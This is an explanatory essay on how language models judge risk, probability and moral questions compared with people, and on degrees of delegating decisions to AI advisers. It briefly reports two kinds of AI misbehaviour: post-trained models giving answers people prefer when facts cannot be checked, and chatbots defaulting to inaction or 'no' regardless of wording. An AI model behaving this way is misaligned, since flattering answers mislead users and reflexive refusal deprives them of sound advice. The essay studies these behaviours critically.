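# How Language Models Judge Differently from People, and When to Delegate Decisions to AI Advisers

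## What is being compared, and what does it mean to delegate a decision?

Language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Some of what people ask only requires looking things up, but much of it calls for judgement, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether a salary offer is fair, or whether to pay off a loan or invest the money. Psychologists have tested how people handle such questions since the middle of the twentieth century and have documented many common mistakes. Researchers now give language models the same tests. The results matter to anyone who uses a model as an AI adviser, a system that recommends a decision the person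 may accept or reject. They matter more to anyone who lets the model act for them.

A judgement is an assessment of what is true, likely or better, whereas a decision commits somebody to a course of action. Two patients may agree that an operation has a 70% chance of ending their knee pain and a 2% chance of a serious complication. One may still book it and the other decline, without either misjudging anything, because they differ in how much they mind the pain and fear the complication. So even if a model judges the chance of pain relief more accurately than a surgeon does, the patient still has to say how much the pain and the risk matter to them, or let the model guess.

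### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. This produces a base model, which continues a text much as the people who wrote the training data might have, with both sound and bad reasoning.

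Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward some answers and penalise others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, developers can check answers and reward the correct ones. People can prefer a wrong answer, so a model trained on both kinds of reward may give an answer people like when no one could check the facts.

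Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step informs the model's later predictions, so the model can split a problem into parts and compare alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science.

Software picks tokens through a process called sampling, which introduces chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one, and a single different token early on can lead to a different conclusion. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation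 mainly to how busy the servers are. They process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models change their answers when a hard legal question is repeated. They took 500 US appeals on which the judges had split two to one, condensed each into the facts and the best arguments for either side, and put every question 20 times, at temperature 0, to three leading models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and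 found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weightings of the same arguments.

Newer models look more consistent, though this depends on the measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly answered eight appraisal questions on each of two cancer-research papers, with about 92% stability across runs. But it gave more than one answer to five of the sixteen questions, and that share is the one comparable to the legal figures. Evaluators can account for such variation by running each case several times on a locked model version with fixed sampling settings, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends. A person who asks only once can't tell whether the model would have answered differently on another run.

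### Three standards for a judgement

Researchers can evaluate a judgement against three standards. The first is agreement with people, meaning whether the model answers as most people, or most experts, do. The second is a normative benchmark, a rule for what one ought to conclude from the information given. The usual benchmark for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far new evidence should move a probability. The usual one for choices is expected utility, which ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The third standard is the real outcome, such as whether the patient had the disease or the borrower repaid.

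Psychologists argued over these standards long before anyone applied them to AI. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) reviews the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that how competent people are judged to be depends on whether the researcher checks for coherence (consistency with logic and probability theory) or correspondence (a match with the facts). For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads and a 0.1 chance of tails is coherent, because the two add up to 1, but wrong about the coin.

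The two standards can also conflict over base rates, which are how common something is before one considers the particular case. People who neglect base rates violate Bayes' rule, and for decades psychologists counted this among the best-established human errors. Dunwoody and two colleagues had people learn from experience, predicting events over 200 trials and seeing whether they were right. The base rates held steady for some participants and kept shifting for others, although relying on them worked equally well in the long run for both groups. Afterwards, the first group followed the base rates 56% of the time and the second group 37%. Giving less weight to a base rate that keeps changing may be reasonable, but a word problem scored by Bayes' rule would not show why people do it.

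A language model can do well by one standard and badly by another. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new, to more than 450 people and a range of models, and asked how each game was likely to turn out. The researchers could estimate the result under optimal play for 78 of the games. People's average judgements matched those estimates with an R² of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.71 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 matched the human judgements less closely than o3 did, so it is a worse guide to what a novice will think of a game, even though it judges the games more accurately.

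Post-training seems to push models in this direction. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) paired 120 base models with their post-trained versions and had both predict 10,050 choices that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The post-trained versions predicted better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in simple lotteries, by about two to one. They argue that post-training draws a model towards conduct people endorse, which is close to how people act in simple choices but far from how they act once they have a grudge or a reputation to consider. The experiment tested predictions of other people's behaviour, so it provides little direct evidence about the quality of a model's advice, but it suggests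 that negotiators should be wary of a model's predictions about the other side.

Which standard matters depends on the user's goal. Someone guessing how a brother will react to an offer for the family house wants a judgement that agrees with people's, while someone with a lump in the neck wants one that matches the outcome. Dunwoody adds goal attainment, which is whether a judgement helped the person who made it achieve their goal. This may be the most relevant standard for decisions, but researchers seldom have the data to apply it.

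### Bias and noise

Judgements can be wrong because of bias, a systematic shift in one direction, or noise, unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Noise can arise between different people, in one person on different days, or in one model on different runs. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but off to one side of the target, while a noisy team's shots scatter.

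The two add up in a simple way. Let the true value be *t*, the individual judgements *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and their mean *m*. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (m - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

or, in words, mean squared error = bias squared + noise squared. (The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero.) Squaring makes large misses costly: one error of 20 counts as much as four errors of 10. Bias and noise enter on equal terms, and Daniel Kahneman, in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, suspected that in many situations noise does significantly more of the damage.

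Suppose the true value is 100. Five people estimate it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and a model gives 110 every time.

| Judge | Bias squared | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five people, taken singly | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The mean of the five people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model beats the average individual, but the mean of the five people's estimates beats the model. Whether AI outperforms humans therefore depends on which humans are compared and whether their estimates are averaged. The mean is exactly 100 only because the example uses tidy numbers. With five independent, unbiased people and the same noise, the expected squared error of the mean is 200/5 = 40, still well below the model's 100. However, averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, and asking this model the question five times gives 110 each time.

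This arithmetic can easily mislead, as a study of criminal sentencing shows. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) had 123 retired judges, GPT, Gemini and Claude pass sentence in two fictional cases. It shows that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were typically closer to the judges' average. These findings don't support the paper's inference that the models are closer to any plausible truth. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the paper uses the judges' average as its benchmark, which sets the judges' bias to zero by construction and counts only their noise against them. If the true value in the example above were 80, the model would do worse than the five people, with a mean squared error of 900 against their 600.

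Consistency by itself is weak evidence of accuracy. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 among the borderline genes, ten times each. Every model returned an identical list on every run, so a user who checked by asking again would have been reassured by all three. But agreement with the reference analysis, measured as shared genes divided by all genes on either list, was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT and 0 for Claude. When Riasat shifted the emphasis of a similar request from statistical significance to size of effect, the overlap between Gemini's lists before and after the change was only 0.08. These results come from a single dataset, and the change of emphasis may have justified some of the change in the answer.

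Low noise can also come from ignoring a relevant consideration. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular case. The models varied far less than the people. They also largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice, whereas people weighed the two together.

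### Experts against formulas

The question of whether to hand judgement to a machine is older than AI advisers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians who weigh facts about a person in their heads with formulas that give each fact a fixed weight and add them up. Meehl found some twenty studies, on matters such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would pass, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%.

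Noise explains part of this, because a clinician may judge the same facts differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, while a formula gives the same answer both times.

Meehl also supplied the best-known objection to always following a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should clearly overrule the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl himself argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula treat too many cases as exceptions, and introduce more errors than they correct.

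Language models fit awkwardly into this debate. You can tell a model about the broken leg, which you can't do with a fixed formula. But its answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt, and nobody can see how it weighs the facts as they can with Meehl's formulas. The old results make it plausible that a machine could judge better than an expert, but each model still needs to be tested separately.

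### The steps of delegation

To delegate is to give another party some or all of the authority to decide or act. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as the allocation of a task. Responsibility and accountability can matter even when a person and a model are equally accurate. In an April 2026 lecture, the legal scholar Eric Posner said that where the two sides are evenly matched, he would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin, "so we can argue about it" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

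People can delegate a decision to a model in degrees. Suppose a woman is considering moving her savings from the bank into a fund. She can ask a model for advice and then decide for herself. She can have it draft a complete order that takes effect only if she approves it. She can let it act within limits, such as by moving up to $500 a month among funds she has listed, and have it refer all other decisions to her. Or she can let it act freely and keep only the power to review the record and shut it off.

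Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The system contacts the approver only when it fails, meets a serious risk or needs permission, so this level is close to acting within limits. The observer has the activity log and an emergency off switch. Some scales name the machine's role instead, so the same label can mean different things. In one scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user and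 the AI takes the lead.

A model may also operate at a different step in practice than on paper. Feng and colleagues say it is an open problem how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. If the woman with the savings approves every draft without reading it, her model is acting freely, even if its settings require her approval.

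## Do language models misjudge probability and risk as people do?

Psychologists usually look for bias by writing two versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that should not matter, then checking whether people answer them differently. Researchers can test a language model the same way. They send it the problem, ask for an answer in a fixed format such as a letter or a number, and repeat this many times because answers vary between runs. Each run counts as one participant. If the original experiment gave both versions to the same person, the researchers put both into one prompt and tell the model to treat them separately.

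Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a well-known pair in 1979. In the first question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Most people take the sure $500 in the first question and the gamble in the second. Yet the final sums are the same:

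| Starting point | If you gamble | If you take the sure option |
|---|---|---|
| You receive $1,000 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely | $1,500 |
| You receive $2,000 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely | $1,500 |

Let *w* be what you already own and *u* the value you put on a given amount of wealth. In both questions, expected utility tells you to take the sure option if

$$u(w + 1500) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w + 1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w + 2000)$$

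and to gamble if the inequality goes the other way. So whoever strictly prefers the sure option in one question should prefer it in the other. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when it might spare them a loss.

### Beliefs and preferences

The first results came from models that are now several generations old. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic problems and found several human-like errors. One was a framing effect, in which choices change depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. According to the review of earlier work in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that intuitive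 reasoning errors appeared as models grew larger and then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families the pair of gambles and fifteen other classic questions, 100 times each. The newest models date from 2024. On the gambles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers every time. They were more uniform than people, since only a majority of people answer this way. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both questions every time.

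Six of the sixteen questions concern preferences, such as how much someone dislikes losses or unknown odds. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. As models improved, their answers became more human-like on the preference questions but more often correct on the belief questions. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

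Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer. They did not test this, but it fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models better at predicting people's choices in simple lotteries. The scoring can be criticized for counting only the sure option in both questions as rational, since someone who likes risk could consistently gamble in both. This matters little for the four largest models, because hardly any of their answers fell outside the rational and human-like categories.

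The gains on beliefs were also limited. In a second experiment, models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random process and forecast the next ones. People tend to expect such a series to stay high or low for longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake. The larger models were nearly correct one step ahead but overestimated persistence five steps ahead. Telling the larger models more about the process made their short-term forecasts worse, although the same information does not affect people's forecasts.

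### Anchoring, framing and longer reasoning

These models answered without the long reasoning that developers have since added. Many psychologists believe that human biases come from quick, intuitive thinking. If so, a model that reasons for longer might show less bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each description had a control version and a treatment version that added an irrelevant detail, such as an anchor (a number that shifts estimates towards it). The seven models came from four families and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Kraishan paired reasoning models with versions that answered directly, varied how much reasoning each could do, and ran each version of each problem ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

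The models answered on a scale with *n* options. The bias score for a problem is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where μ_C and μ_T are the mean answers to the control and treatment versions, and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people would go. If the means are 3.0 and 4.2 on a 7-point scale and *k* is +1, the score is 1.2/6 = 0.2, or a fifth of the way across the scale.

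| Bias | What it does to people | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls their estimate | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Gain or loss wording changes their choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | They favour evidence for what they believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
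| Escalation | Past investment keeps them in a failing plan | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Easily recalled events seem more common | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing went in the opposite direction, and so did loss aversion, confirmation and escalation in all seven models. But only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable after correction for testing six biases at once. Each bias was tested with only five problems, so the thousands of calls give precise estimates of how the models handle those problems but much weaker evidence of how they would handle others.

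Reasoning did not reliably reduce these biases. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 further from zero than those of their direct-answering counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. However, the amount of reasoning varied little. Claude used 620 tokens on average when allowed up to 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. It is therefore unclear whether much longer reasoning would reduce the biases.

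Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect. A bias that is the opposite of the human one is still a bias, because the answer still depends on a detail that should not matter. Someone who checks a model only for human errors could miss it.

### Gambles and card games

Reasoning models look better when the problem states all the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles, in several versions, to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They compared each set of choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff, meaning the average winnings over many plays. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, correlated with that agent's at 0.86 or more. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational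 models, which answer without long reasoning, and 0.14 for people. The researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility, so the 0.14 figure overstates how badly people choose in general.

None of the leading models correlated with people above 0.42. The order of the options and gain or loss wording changed the conversational models' choices more than people's, so these models were not simply more human. Training seems to account for much of the difference. When Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to the payoff maximiser.

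Choices also changed when a gamble appeared as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. The conversational models moved sharply away from choosing by expected payoff and the leading reasoning models moved less, while people moved towards it. A model's answer about an investment may therefore depend on whether the user describes the odds or pastes in past returns.

Ge and colleagues' rational agent is risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of $1,000 as much as a sure $500. Many people would rather have the sure $500, which is consistent with expected utility theory because a second $500 may be worth less to them than the first. A high correlation with this payoff-maximising agent shows that a model calculates well, but not that its choices suit the people they affect.

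*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment comparing five models with 360 students in Xi'an, 120 on each of three standard tasks. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks and have to discover that the two with the bigger immediate rewards leave them worse off in the long run. All five models did better than the students. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students. The other four models did better, but their errors came more often from sticking to the old rule, while the students made more random mistakes. The comparison may favor the models because their prompts listed their earlier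 choices and results, while the students saw their results round by round and probably had to rely more on memory.

The Cambridge Gambling Task tests risk-taking when the odds are known. Players see ten red and blue boxes, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while the students often failed to when the numbers of red and blue boxes were close. The students bet little when the odds were poor and much more when they were good. The models adjusted their bets far less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. Those two earned the highest total scores. Claude also beat the students, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini did worse.

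### Why the studies disagree

Results on framing conflict most clearly:

| Study | Models and task | Effect of gain or loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Four large models of 2023 and 2024, classic pair of gambles | Human pattern in three, none in the fourth |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Six models answering with one letter | Strong, in the human direction |
| Ge and colleagues | Conversational models, stated gambles | Strong |
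| Ge and colleagues | Reasoning models, stated gambles | Little or none |
| Kraishan | Seven models, management decisions on a rating scale | Reversed |

In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the models chose, for example, between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same outcomes were described as losses, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the safe option 27 percentage points less often and Llama 4 Maverick 79 points less often, with four other models in between. All six had to answer directly, which may partly explain the large effect.

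The age of the models can explain some of the conflict. Kraishan took the 30 problems from a benchmark whose creators had reported human-like biases across 20 earlier models. But Kraishan and Ge and colleagues both tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and still got different results, so the difference in tasks probably matters more here. A reasoning model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs, which is the same under either wording, but it has no such value to calculate when rating how strongly a manager should back a project.

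Even a harmless opening message can change how much bias a model shows. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, asked eight models from 2024 the same questions with and without an earlier, neutral message from the user. The message increased the average size of the bias in seven of them, for example from 0.350 to 0.436 in Llama 3.1 8B on a scale up to 1. In the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average fell from 0.393 to 0.293. Most bias tests use a single prompt, but people often ask for advice mid-conversation.

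The classic problems and their solutions may also be in a model's training data. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. One of their tests used the conjunction rule, which is that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. In the best-known example, people read about a politically engaged woman named Linda and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller.

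Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 runs. In an adapted version, which also asked about an occupation with or without membership of an activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 new scenarios it was wrong 54% of the time. These results show that a perfect score on a famous problem can be useless as evidence about similar problems. They do not prove that Jev had memorised the original, and a specialised model may fail where a general one would not.

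The size of Jev's framing effect depends on how it is measured. On the original problem, loss wording reduced its choice of the safe option only from 100% to 97%, compared with a drop from 72% to 22% among people in the classic study. But the probability Jev gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. A researcher who recorded only the choices would have found almost no framing effect, yet software that acts only above a certain probability could behave quite differently under the two wordings.

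### Models of late 2026

Most of these experiments tested models that developers have since replaced. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly on newly written problems. One set concerned base rates. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the condition is

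$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%$$

People often guess far too high because they neglect how rare the condition is. In a trial round, the models' answers were so close to correct that Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests of base-rate neglect.

Irrelevant anchors had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5, but GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, which left little room for an anchor to shift its estimates. In the small Qwen3-8B, estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. Jhang also did not confirm a preference for the status quo or for a preset option, but this does not rule one out.

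People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang found the opposite in GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a result that resembles Kraishan's reversals. When Jhang revealed an outcome and asked the models what they would have predicted without it, they gave it a slightly lower probability than when they predicted it in advance. Jhang could not tell why, and the models may have known some of the scenarios, which were already published.

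Anchoring looks stronger in models that can search for information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports clear anchoring effects for ten models, and newer or larger models were not always less affected. The shift was 9.6 for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models answer most textbook probability problems correctly, but an irrelevant number can still shift their answers in some settings.

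### Prompts that reduce bias

Telling a model to be rational helps only a little. When Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, rational answers increased by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29% on the three questions they tested.

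General warnings can also backfire. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such prompts made GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B much less likely to favour whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on tests of judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs.

More specific instructions have had mixed results. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average anchoring score fell on all five problems, but only by 0.015 on average from about 0.16, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut the effect of irrelevant anchors on Qwen3-8B by almost two-thirds but increased it in another open model, gpt-oss-120b. It also made Sonnet 5.5 slightly less accurate on base rates.

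Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards with details about the options. GPT-4.1's framing gap shrank from 62 percentage points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards spoke against the risky option, so some of GPT-4.1's improvement may have come from having better reasons to choose the safe one.

None of these methods is reliable enough for a user to assume that it has worked. A user can check more safely by repeating the psychologists' experiment, asking once about the chance of success and once, in a new conversation, about the chance of failure. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary of *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), this change in wording altered the type of recommendation in about a third of high-stakes cases across seven models. Most of the changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few reversed the recommendation.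 If the advice changes, the user knows that it depends partly on the wording and can ask for the reasoning under both descriptions.

### Does less bias make a better decision maker?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove these biases. They argue that many biases are shortcuts that work well in the right circumstances. They also argue that removing a bias does not make a model neutral, because someone has to decide what the corrected answer should be, and some choices have no neutral option. In their main example, framing, patients prefer a treatment described as having 90% survival to one described as having 10% mortality, although the figures are equivalent. A doctor may choose the more hopeful description after considering the alternatives, in which case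 the wording gives the patient information beyond the number.

The betting task supports their conclusion. Betting 95% of one's points on the more likely colour every time gives the highest expected score. If a player starts with 1,000 points and does this for ten rounds, with six boxes of one colour and four of the other, the expected number of wins is six. Each win multiplies the points by 1.95 and each loss by 0.05, so six wins and four losses leave 1,000 × 1.95⁶ × 0.05⁴, or about a third of a point. With the same results, a player who bets 25%, roughly what the students bet at poor odds, ends with about 1,207 points.

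The bold strategy still has the higher average, about 5,700 points against 1,600, because a few long winning runs produce very high scores. This helps to explain why o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored so well. The strategy can be a sensible way to play for points, but it would be a terrible way to manage a pension. The students' caution is an error by the usual benchmark, yet it is the better policy for someone who cannot afford to lose everything.

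The argument is much weaker for other biases. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. As the sum rose from 2 to 12, the implied sentence rose from 6.3 to 6.8 months. No defendant, judge or victim has an interest in a sentence that depends on dice. Similarly, a model that breaks the conjunction rule by ranking two events together as more likely than one of them has the probabilities wrong, whatever the user wants. An adviser should be free of such errors, even if people make them too.

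Dentella and colleagues are right that a lower bias score alone does not make a model a better decision maker, but they give little reason to keep errors of fact or logic. Attitudes to risk are different, because they belong to the person who bears the consequences. A reasoning model that tends to favour the option with the highest expected payoff may recommend bigger risks than its user can bear. Someone who asks a model about investing their savings should state the most they could stand to lose before asking which option is best.

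## How do their moral and social judgements differ from ours?

Moral judgements are harder to check than probability estimates, because no equivalent of Bayes' rule settles whether a doctor may let one patient die to save five. Researchers therefore rely on weaker tests. They compare a model's answers with people's, and they check whether its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used both tests across four studies. The models tested were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which developers have since replaced.

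### Doing nothing and saying no

Study 1 compared the models' answers to 22 problems with those of a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. Nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Almost all of their extra altruism therefore came from problems in which the altruistic option was to carry on as before. A model that was merely biased towards inaction would produce the same figures.

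The other thirteen problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. They set utilitarian reasoning, which favours the act with the best consequences, against deontological rules, which forbid some acts whatever the consequences. Psychologists have known since about 1990 that people judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. The models showed this omission bias more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A model that was just strict about rules would have favoured inaction only when acting broke one.

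In Study 2, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias appeared again, along with a second bias that people did not share: most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was put. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate runs into serious trouble. You could ask an adviser about it in either of these ways:

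| Your question | What "no" tells you to do |
|---|---|
| Should I leave the call and help? | Stay on the call |
| Should I stay on the call instead of helping? | Leave and help |

An adviser that says "no" to both questions has recommended opposite acts in the same situation. You would probably ask only once, get a clear answer and never learn that the other wording would have reversed the advice. An adviser with only omission bias would tell you to stay on the call under both wordings. The bias toward "no" and omission bias reinforce each other in the first question and oppose each other in the second.

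Invented dilemmas might exaggerate these biases, so Study 3 used everyday ones, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Cheung and colleagues compared four models with 491 people, and both biases appeared again in the models. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

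To look for the cause, Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pre-trained, one that Meta had fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot, and Centaur, which had been trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, so these biases probably come from post-training rather than from imitating human writing. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and cannot show which part of post-training is responsible.

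Maier told Dolan that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of answers to find such biases. One reason may be that a rater usually sees only one wording of a question. A "no" to either wording can look thoughtful by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers.

### Which findings survive relabelling?

If a model tends to answer "no" regardless of the question, it might favour other labels too. Oh and Demberg (2025) raised this objection in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* against an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto. Takemoto had given models the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies. He concluded that the models largely shared human preferences, such as saving people before pets.

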